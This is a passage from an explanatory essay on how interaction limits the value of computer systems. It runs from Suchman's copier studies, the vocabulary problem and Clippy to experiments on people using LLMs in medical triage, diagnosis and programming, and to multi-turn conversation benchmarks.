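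*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) calls Suchman's book a landmark principled challenge to the assumptions of AI. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, disputed its argument in 1993, replying that a program working with symbols could also adjust its plans as circumstances changed. Some of the trouble at the copier supports them, since a sensor that counted pages might have detected that the user had loaded only one. Suchman had considered such a test and thought it would fix one case of the problem but leave others. Her films are strong evidence against designs that treat a fixed plan as the user's intention, but they don't show what a machine with much better perception could do.

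Suchman's sessions also do not show how often such trouble happens. She chose difficult tasks and beginners because their mistakes would reveal work that practised users do without noticing, so nobody can use the sessions to estimate how much time an ordinary office loses at the copier.

### What people call things

The users who couldn't find the document cover didn't know what the designers meant by the name. The same difficulty arises when the user supplies the name and the program has to recognise it. Researchers at Bell Laboratories measured how often two people would choose the same name for the same thing.

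Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1983), in *Statistical Semantics*, had people describe various things in their own words and reduced each description to single words and short phrases. The things included operations for editing text, 50 common objects, 64 items for sale and 188 recipes. For each set, the researchers made a table of how often people had used each word for each thing. Here is part of the one for editing:

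| Operation | Times people used "change" | Times people used "remove" | Times people used "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 22 | 21 | 0 |
| Replace | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Move | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| Transpose | 41 | 5 | 27 |

People used "change" 183 times, across all five operations. If a program always interpreted it as "replace", the best single guess, it would be right only about a third of the time. "Reverse" is a much better clue because people used it for only one operation, but few thought of it.

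The researchers then calculated how likely two people are to agree on a name. If a share *p*ᵢ of people use word *i* for an object, the chance that two people picked at random both use that word is *p*ᵢ², so the chance that they agree on any word is the sum of these squares:

chance of agreement = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, report that in all five areas they studied, two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.20. Agreement can be this low even when one word is clearly the favourite. If 30% of people prefer one word for an operation and the rest are evenly divided among five others, at 14% each, the chance that two people agree is 0.3² + 5 × 0.14², or about 19%. A designer who named each command with the first word that came to mind could therefore expect new users to guess a different word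 at least four times out of five. Hiring an expert would not have helped much, since experts were no more consistent than novices.

The researchers proposed letting a program recognise many words for each thing and give more weight to the more common ones. Durusau, who blogs about such problems, quotes their finding that this could raise success rates three- to fivefold. If a word was still ambiguous, the program could let the user choose from a short list of likely meanings, just as Ben could have texted Maya the names of both Italian restaurants.

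A poorly chosen name does less harm once people have learned it. In another experiment of the period, typists new to computers spent two hours learning simple text editors, and it made little difference whether the commands had the names people most often chose for themselves. The vocabulary problem is therefore worst for beginners and occasional users. Users can also misunderstand the program's words. Gaines points out in *Designing Expert Systems for Usability* that expert systems usually ask questions in specialist terms, with no assurance that users understand them as the makers intended. The patient with the swollen feet would have given such a system a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

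### Norman's two gulfs

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Donald Norman gave designers general terms for these difficulties. The *gulf of execution* is the distance between what a person wants to do and what a device lets her do. The *gulf of evaluation* is the work of finding out the device's state and whether she has done what she wanted.

Norman's refrigerator had two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food. One control set the thermostat of the only cooling unit and the other divided the cold air between the two compartments, so changing either one affected both compartments. This created a gulf of execution, because someone whose freezer was too cold could not fix it by turning only the freezer control, as the labels suggested, without also changing the fresh food temperature. There was also a gulf of evaluation, because the temperature took a day to settle and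 people could not tell until then whether a new setting had worked. At the copier, the search for the document cover is an example of the gulf of execution, and taking the new screen as a sign of success is an example of the gulf of evaluation.

Designers can sometimes bridge these gulfs with simple measures. The introduction to the journal issue in which Furnas and colleagues published their first results describes business customers who wanted more training on their new telephone systems, even after a session of up to two hours. Tests showed that a card summarising the features helped a great deal, while practising on the telephone during the session made no significant difference. The researchers cut the training to an hour, and customers who taught themselves did as well as those taught in groups. The telephones hadn't changed, so this is direct evidence that conditions of use can limit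 what people get from a capable machine. It also shows that improving those conditions doesn't always require a machine with interactive competence.

### How much time people lose

Films and word counts show where trouble occurs. To measure how much time people lose to it, Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues (2004) had 111 people keep a diary of frustrating experiences with computers. Participants recorded what happened each time, how long it took to fix and how much further time they lost, for example on redoing work. They reported losing between 47% and 53% of their time at the computer, depending on the group. Without extreme cases, the figure was still above 38%. Lazar, Jones and Shneiderman (2006) then had 50 people keep similar records at work, and they reported losing about 43% of their computer time.

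Hertzum and Hornbæk repeated the research with 234 participants in *Frustration: Still a Common User Experience* (2023). This time people lost between 11% and 20% of their time. Part of the fall may reflect who took part, because the two groups were not samples of the same population. But the fall is large, and it came before most people had used an LLM. Faster machines, more reliable networks and better conventional design may account for much of it.

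Amdahl's law implies that removing all the frustration would have roughly doubled a person's useful time at the losses reported in 2004, and would add between 12% and 25% at those reported in 2023. The 2023 gain is worth having, but frustration at that level is hardly the main limit on what a person can do.

Only some of the lost time was due to interaction problems. The causes people named most often in 2004 were error messages, dropped network connections, long downloads and features they couldn't find. A dropped connection delays a user however well the program interacts with her. Participants also estimated the lost minutes themselves, and people who agree to record their frustrations may notice more of them than usual.

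However, diaries leave out whatever people never attempted. A manager who once failed to make a chart in a spreadsheet may have asked a colleague to make her charts ever since, and she would record no lost time. Such studies can locate breakdowns and count the minutes spent on them, but they can't show what people would have achieved with easier software, or how much faster software itself would have improved.

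### The paperclip

In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft tried to help users who couldn't find the right feature or didn't know it existed. Their project, Lumière, used a person's actions to infer what she was trying to do. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described it in *The Lumière Project* (1998).

They began with an experiment in which volunteers worked in Excel and believed that a computer was giving them advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who were watching a copy of the screen. The experts could often work out what a volunteer wanted, but they were seldom sure, and their wrong guesses did harm. A volunteer would assume that the advice was relevant and try the feature it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and sent more advice of the same kind. Even human experts could get caught in a loop like the one at the copier, because they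 could see what the user did but couldn't ask her what she wanted.

Lumière therefore worked with probabilities. It recorded clues such as a user opening several menus without choosing anything, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing what she had just done. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which things make which others more or less likely, combined these clues with an estimate of her skill. The simplest version of the calculation uses Bayes' rule:

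*P*(needs help | clues) = *P*(clues | needs help) *P*(needs help) / *P*(clues)

Suppose that 10% of users need help at a given moment. Of those who do, 60% search through menus and 50% pause. Of those who don't, 10% search and 25% pause. If searching and pausing are independent within each group, 3% of all users need help and do both (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5), while 2.25% do both without needing help (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.25). The chance that a user who does both needs help is therefore 3 / 5.25, or about 57%.

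That may still be too low to justify interrupting her. If good advice saves her 30 seconds and a needless interruption wastes 60, the program should offer help only when the chance that she needs it is above 60 / (30 + 60), or 67%. With these invented figures, it should not interrupt her.

The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped in Office 97, left out much of this. Users could type a question in ordinary words, and Bayesian methods picked the help topics most likely to answer it. But simpler rules controlled unrequested advice, and the program kept no lasting record of a user's skill. The assistant appeared as a cartoon character, by default a paperclip that soon became known as Clippy. When a user typed "Dear" and a name, it popped up with a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offering help.

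That guess was usually right. But most people who begin a letter know how to write one, so identifying the task did not show whether the user wanted help. The assistant also kept offering help to people who had repeatedly declined it. Microsoft switched the assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, mocked it in that version's advertising, and dropped it from Office 2007.

The rejection of Clippy is weak evidence about Lumière, because Microsoft never released the full model to the public. It's also unclear how much of the dislike came from bad inference. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people treat computers, tried a version of Clippy that asked users whether its help was good. If they said no, it expressed indignation on their behalf and offered to help them complain to Microsoft. Nass reported that people loved it, although its advice was no better than before.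 Users may judge a program by its manners as well as its competence, so their approval isn't a reliable measure of either.

### Talking to a speaker in the kitchen

Siri, Alexa and similar assistants brought spoken requests into ordinary homes from 2011 onward. Bentley and colleagues (2018) analysed 65,499 requests to Google Home speakers in 88 homes and found that people mainly asked them to play music, give information and control devices such as lights. Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of such assistants and described their findings in Norman's terms. The interviewees had little idea what the assistant could do and no good way to find out, so many settled for simple tasks such as setting a timer.

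With voice assistants, starting an exchange was easier than repairing one. In an anecdote from UX Magazine's *What I Meant Was*, a child asks Siri how to say in Spanish that she wants the big cheeseburger, and Siri offers web pages. When she explains that she wants a translation, Siri apologizes. The writer thought the children in her car minded Siri's mistakes less than how hard it was to recover from them. Some adults also make more conversation with these systems than the systems can use. *Evaluating Older Users’ Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes earlier research in which older people took more turns and used more social words than younger people, who kept to the task.

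An experiment that predates these products suggests why speech alone didn't help more. Suchman describes how Julie Burke (1982) had instructors explain how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape or in writing. Whether instructor and learner could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Instructors on tape gave long descriptions, trying to anticipate every difficulty. Face to face, they said very little at first, watched the learner, and added more only when needed.

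### What conversation with LLMs changed

LLMs have solved most of the vocabulary problem. A user can ask one to swap two words, reverse them or put the second one first, and get the same result each time. A current model with a microphone and a camera could also have detected much of what Suchman recorded in her first column, so it could probably have told the users at the copier that they had closed the wrong part.

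In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, including Horvitz from the Lumière project, studied whether LLMs build common ground with users. They compared people's conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which one person helped another book hotels, restaurants and trains. They classified each turn by its contribution to mutual understanding, such as clarifying a request or following it up. The LLMs were three times less likely than the human helpers to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up with a further request. Conversations with an early grounding failure were more likely to break down later.

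These ratios probably overstate the difference. The human helpers had to ask for the day and destination to book a train, but many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a poem about autumn, don't require a question. Early failures may also be linked to later ones because some requests are hard throughout, in which case an early question would not have prevented the later failures. The logs come from models several generations old, so tests of clarifying questions are a better guide to what newer models do. Still, the models in these logs behaved rather like Burke's instructors on tape, who answered at length and hoped to have covered what the listener needed.

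The remaining difficulties differ from the old ones. Users no longer have to know the name of a command, but an empty text box doesn't show them what a program can do, as a menu does. Checking the result has also become harder in some ways. An old program produced an error message when it didn't recognise a command, whereas an LLM that misreads an underspecified request usually produces a fluent answer to a slightly different one. If Maya asks for a table at the Italian place and gets a polite confirmation for the restaurant round the corner, she may not read the address. She is then like the user who took four good copies of page one as proof that she was using the copier correctly.

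Logs are a poor record of failures like hers. Researchers can count the users who rephrase a request or complain about an answer, but not those who don't notice a mistake. Many conversations stop after the first answer, and the log doesn't show whether the user was satisfied, gave up or left with the wrong idea. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what each user was trying to find out and what they believed when they finished.

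## Controlled experiments on people working with capable systems

An experimenter can avoid the gaps in chat logs by setting the question herself and asking each person for an answer at the end. If she also gives the question to the program alone, and to people who don't have the program, she can compare how well people and the program do separately with how well they do together. The blind trial of MYCIN provided only the separate scores, because none of the doctors worked with the program.

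Researchers speak of *augmentation* if people do better with a program than without it, and of *synergy* if the pair does better than either the person or the program alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. Suppose a student scores 50% on a test, a program scores 90%, and the student scores 70% when she can consult the program. Her score rose by 20 points, only half of the 40 the program could have added. If the way people use capable software limits its value, we should see similar shortfalls in experiments.

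### Ten illnesses and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions a reader should consider.

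Each participant read one or two scenarios, imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups consulted an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios.

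On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases.

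The gap of 60 points in naming conditions probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, which favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choices of the level of care are a fairer comparison because each answer was a single option. That gap was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The researchers registered the experiment with users in advance but added the tests of the models alone afterwards.

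### What users typed and what they took away

The transcripts show where relevant conditions dropped out:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from about 95% with the full scenario to 69% in the conversation, and then by at least half in the user's answer. If the models had extracted every symptom and users had still accepted suggestions at the same rate, users would have been right in roughly 48% of cases, about as often as the control group. If users had instead recognised every relevant condition the models mentioned, they would have been right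 in 69%. Getting the answer across to users would therefore have helped more than getting better information out of them.

To find out what went wrong at the first step, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user gave only part of the necessary information in the first message. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. A doctor taking a history expects patients to leave things out and asks about symptoms they didn't think worth mentioning.

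The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended calling part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number. Better communication from users would not have prevented these errors, so they reflect unreliable models rather than poor interaction.

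At the second step, users had to choose among the conditions a model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users named, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is a less reliable sign in a model than in a friend, because a model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Another participant was more careful and held back a symptom to see whether the model's suggestion would fit it.

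These results date from autumn 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. The participants also earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache might take more care and could check her neck for stiffness if prompted. But she might also be frightened, and she would not have a written summary of her case. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

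### Examination questions and imitation patients

Bean and colleagues tested two ways a developer might have predicted this result without recruiting people. They first gave the models 236 medical licensing examination questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. For some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the examination questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

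They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge and to use simple language. These imitation patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the real users. They were also more consistent than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none. Real users did no better on the scenarios where the imitation patients named the right conditions than on the others. A developer could correct for an average that was too high, but one who relied on this test would also have worked on the wrong scenarios.

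### Doctors with a second opinion

Members of the public may do badly because they can't judge medical advice, but doctors should have less trouble with this. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf tested this in the 1990s on an earlier generation of programs. For *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), they trained 216 doctors and final-year medical students to use either QMR, the Pittsburgh group's set of desktop tools, or a rival called ILIAD. Each participant listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first without the program and then with it.

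The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of the lists before consultation and on 45.4% afterwards. In 12.0% of cases the consultation added the correct diagnosis, and in 6.0% a participant who had listed it dropped it. The other 82% of consultations did not change whether the list included it. Students gained more than experienced doctors, and users of QMR gained more than users of ILIAD. The study had no group that considered the cases twice without consulting a system, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thought.

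The study doesn't show how much the programs could have contributed, since it didn't score them alone. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* had scored four programs alone in 1994, including ILIAD and QMR. It used 105 case summaries written by ten expert clinicians, and the testers entered each case in the vocabulary of the program's developer. As with MYCIN, even these scores therefore depended on the people who had prepared the cases.

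*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reused six cases from that set to test GPT-4. Nobody had published them, so they couldn't have been in its training data. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through as many as they could. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and the next steps they would take. Half had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave the GPT-4 group a median score of 76% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

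The model's score when working alone comes from only three attempts at each case, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors had no such prompt, and only eight of the 50 used LLMs every week. Goh and colleagues therefore suggested training doctors to write prompts, building ready-made prompts into hospital software, or having the model point out findings that don't fit the doctor's diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial didn't test why the model's advantage was lost when doctors used it. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted their first impressions.

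Two other experiments suggest that the loss depends on the task and on how the model presents its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing a patient's care, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without, even though the trial drew on the same three institutions as Goh and colleagues' trial and began within a day of it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* kept GPT-4 fixed and varied how it explained its diagnoses of published image cases. The form of the explanation affected doctors' accuracy. This is close to the ideal test of the claim about use, because a better layout adds nothing to the model's knowledge.

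### When two do worse than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them had measured people alone, a system alone and the two together, and they yielded 370 separate results. To compare a percentage of correct answers with, say, a rating of quality, the researchers divided each difference between averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary from person to person. With a small correction for sample size, this gives a measure called *Hedges' g*:

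*g* ≈ (average of the pair − average of whichever was better alone) / standard deviation

On average, the pairs did slightly worse than the better of the two would have done alone (*g* = −0.23) and substantially better than people alone (+0.64). So the programs usually helped, but people usually failed to get their full benefit. Compared with the better of the two alone, pairs did worse at choosing among fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better at creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though there were too few of these results to rule out chance.

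It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the program, the pair beat both, with a *g* of +0.46. Where the program was better, the pair fell well short of it, at −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments, detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. Both used the same interface and a program that was right 73% of the time. The original figures are the scores for people, programs and pairs. The rest of the table follows from them if people and programs make their mistakes independently:

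| Out of 100 cases | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone is right | 73 | 73 |
| Person alone is right | 55 | 81 |
| Both are right | 40 | 59 |
| Only the program is right | 33 | 14 |
| Only the person is right | 15 | 22 |
| Neither is right | 12 | 5 |
| Pair is right, if the person always knows whom to trust | 88 | 95 |
| Pair is right in the experiment | 69 | 90 |

With hotel reviews, a person who rejects the program's advice too often (*under-reliance*) loses some of the 33 cases in which only the program is right, and a person who accepts it too readily (*over-reliance*) loses some of the 15 in which only she is right. Someone who accepts everything still gets 73, so a pair scores below the program only because of rejections. The actual result of 69 is what people would get if they accepted the program's answer at random in about 78% of disagreements.

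With birds, the danger is reversed, because a person who accepts all the program's answers falls from 81 to 73, while one who ignores them stays at 81 and misses the 14 cases the program could have added. To reach 90, people had to choose the right answer in about 31 of the 36 cases where only they or only the program had it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust a program. The independence assumption is generous because a difficult case tends to be difficult for everyone, so the best possible scores are probably lower than 88 and 95.

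This explains why better explanations and confidence levels, which many designers had hoped would help, made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. A user who can't judge a diagnosis may be no better at judging the reasons for it. It also suggests giving the user and the program different parts of the job, so that the user doesn't have to judge the program's answers. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work this way.

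The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the figures from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Pairs that divided the work did better on both measures, and this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The division of work may not have caused the improvement, because those experiments may differ from the others in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

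Chance could explain the difference between the two estimates, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. Better systems could also produce a larger loss even if people benefited more from them. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, a program scores 70 alone, and together they score 68, a loss of 2 points compared with the program alone. If a new program scores 90 alone and 80 with the person, the person's gain from using a program rises from 8 points to 20, but the loss rises from 2 to 10.

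### Experienced programmers slow down

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied programmers doing their own work, whereas the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment and in the trials with doctors worked on cases prepared for them. METR's paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. For those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from late 2024 and early 2025.

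The developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning forecast even larger reductions. AI increased the time by 19%, yet after the study the developers believed it had reduced it by 20%. The plausible effects ranged from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the developers were plainly wrong to believe they had gone faster.

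Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked knowledge the developers had never written down, such as how their project had always handled a certain kind of case. This is a failure of common ground. Another was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The other three were the size of the projects, the developers' excessive optimism about AI, and their familiarity with the code, which left the AI little to add. Interaction therefore contributed to the problem, but the trial can't show how much.

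A trial without some of these obstacles produced a different result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers at Google the same programming task and found that those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the estimate was imprecise. The researchers had defined the task in advance, so it depended less on what any one developer knew. But the tools and programmers also differed between the trials, so better specification may not explain the whole difference.

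METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though both results were also compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the trial required developers to do half of their tasks without AI. Some refused to take part on those terms. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

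The first trial had a milder form of this problem. One participating developer says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also preferred to submit neat, well-defined tasks, although he thought AI might have saved more time on large, open-ended ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate what the second trial had missed. Under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, its estimate was a 20% speedup, compared with 6% in the data as a whole.

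If AI did turn a slowdown into a speedup within a year, the cause could be more capable models, different tools, or both. The developers were experienced programmers in both trials, and nobody had taught them a new way of communicating. But they had moved from chatting in an editor to using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which search a project for themselves and work for long stretches while the developer does something else. Such an agent needs less explanation because it can read some of the context that developers previously had to supply. An experiment that changed only the models or only the tools could separate the two effects.

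METR is considering several new designs, including shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. It also uses surveys. In one published in May, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people work and how much more value they produce, since a developer may use AI to write things that wouldn't otherwise have been worth the time. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. Its first trial supports that caution, because the developers' estimates were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

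### Leaving the person out

If GPT-4 scored 92% alone and doctors using it scored 76%, the obvious remedy might be to do without the doctors. On this reading, the experiments show that interaction limits the value of software only when its owners insist on keeping a person involved, and the limit disappears once a system is good enough to act alone.

There is some reason to be cautious about how good the systems were. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies in which generative models, most of them now old, averaged 52.1% accuracy in diagnosis. That was no better overall than doctors and clearly worse than specialists. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that averages can hide rare but disastrous errors, and a person who catches those may be worth having even if she lowers the average. Newer models have probably weakened the objection about accuracy more than the one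 about rare errors.

A more lasting difficulty is that the systems in these experiments never really worked alone. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without doctors, because clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them up. It is fairly easy to remove the doctor who reads the summary, but without the one who wrote it, the model has to get the same information from the patient. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the conversations first went wrong at this step.

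The case for leaving people out is therefore stronger when the system can get everything it needs from documents or instruments. A program that reads X-rays already has the image, and a radiologist who overrules it at the wrong moments may only make the result worse. A patient deciding whether to call an ambulance can't be left out in the same way, because she knows where it hurts and has to act on the advice.

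Software development lies somewhere in between. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often implement the main function of a task correctly in projects from their trial. The agents typically did not meet all the projects' requirements for documentation, tests or style. A maintainer could write those requirements down once, so the developer would not need to stay involved just to repeat them for each task. The developer would still have to decide which faults were worth fixing and which features the project should have.

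## Tests with simulated users and partners

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people to test three models, and the models were out of date by the time the results appeared. Developers who release a new model every few months can't wait that long, so most tests of conversation use a *simulated user*, a program (usually an LLM) that plays the human side. One group ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations for about $5,000. Simulation also lets researchers repeat the same conversation many times and change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with people.

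### One instruction in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took tasks that models already did well and split each instruction across several messages. In one arithmetic problem, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. He loses 8 an hour and so gains 12, which makes the answer five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours, which is reasonable on the information so far but has to be corrected once the user mentions the melting.

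GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had every piece of the instruction and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about the target would normally get it next. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The model could try an answer after every message, and only its best attempt counted, so it had more chances than with the full instruction.

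The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each instruction. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Laban and colleagues give these scores for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
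| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are quality scores out of 100. GPT-4.1 kept 49% to 77% of its score, depending on the task, with an average of 62%. The average loss across all 15 models was 39%.

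The middle column is a control. When the models received the same reworded pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models often failed when the information arrived bit by bit, even though they could do the same tasks when given all of it at once, so the failure is an interaction problem in the strict sense.

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts, *aptitude* and *unreliability*. A model's aptitude on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over repeated runs, and its unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the instruction came in pieces, GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71 and its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24, so the gap grew from 14 points to 47. Averaged over the models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

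This division between aptitude and reliability is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model solves a right-or-wrong problem in all ten runs with the full instruction and in six of ten in conversation. Its 90th percentile score is still 100, but its 10th percentile has dropped from 100 to 0. By these definitions it has lost no aptitude and become as unreliable as possible, though the only change is that its success rate fell to 60%. The figures do show that the same model with the same instruction sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the trouble often starts with something that varies from run to run.

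In the conversations, models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their own wrong answers even after the user supplied the missing fact. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Models that reason at length before replying did no better. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

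GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when an instruction was split into only two parts, so the problem isn't limited to instructions cut into many small pieces. Warning the models that information would arrive in stages raised scores by about 1%. Having the user repeat everything said so far in each message recovered more, about 15% to 20%. The researchers recommend that chatbot users ask the model to collect all the requirements into one instruction, then paste it into a new conversation.

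### A dispute over the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misread what users mean, rather than because they are simply unreliable. People leave out whatever seems obvious to them, each in their own way, and a model that knows nothing about the individual assumes what an average user would mean. The researchers consider early answers a reasonable habit, because developers train models to be helpful and penalize evasive replies. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to determine what the user wants.

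The proposed remedy is a *mediator*, a second LLM that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another LLM wrote after comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% for full instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking rose from 60.8% to 81.9%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 56.5% with a memory system that looked up facts the user had mentioned, and to 54.7% with a plain summary of the conversation.

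The mediator works, but the theory behind it is less convincing. By the end of a conversation, the simulated user has normally revealed every piece of information, and a mediator couldn't restore any that was missing. The rules the mediator learned also have little to do with individual users. One was to gather the numbers and relationships the user had provided and ignore the AI's own replies. Ignoring those replies keeps the model from relying on its earlier wrong answers, which is what Laban and colleagues blamed. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, tries to reduce the same clutter by condensing the chat history in the background.

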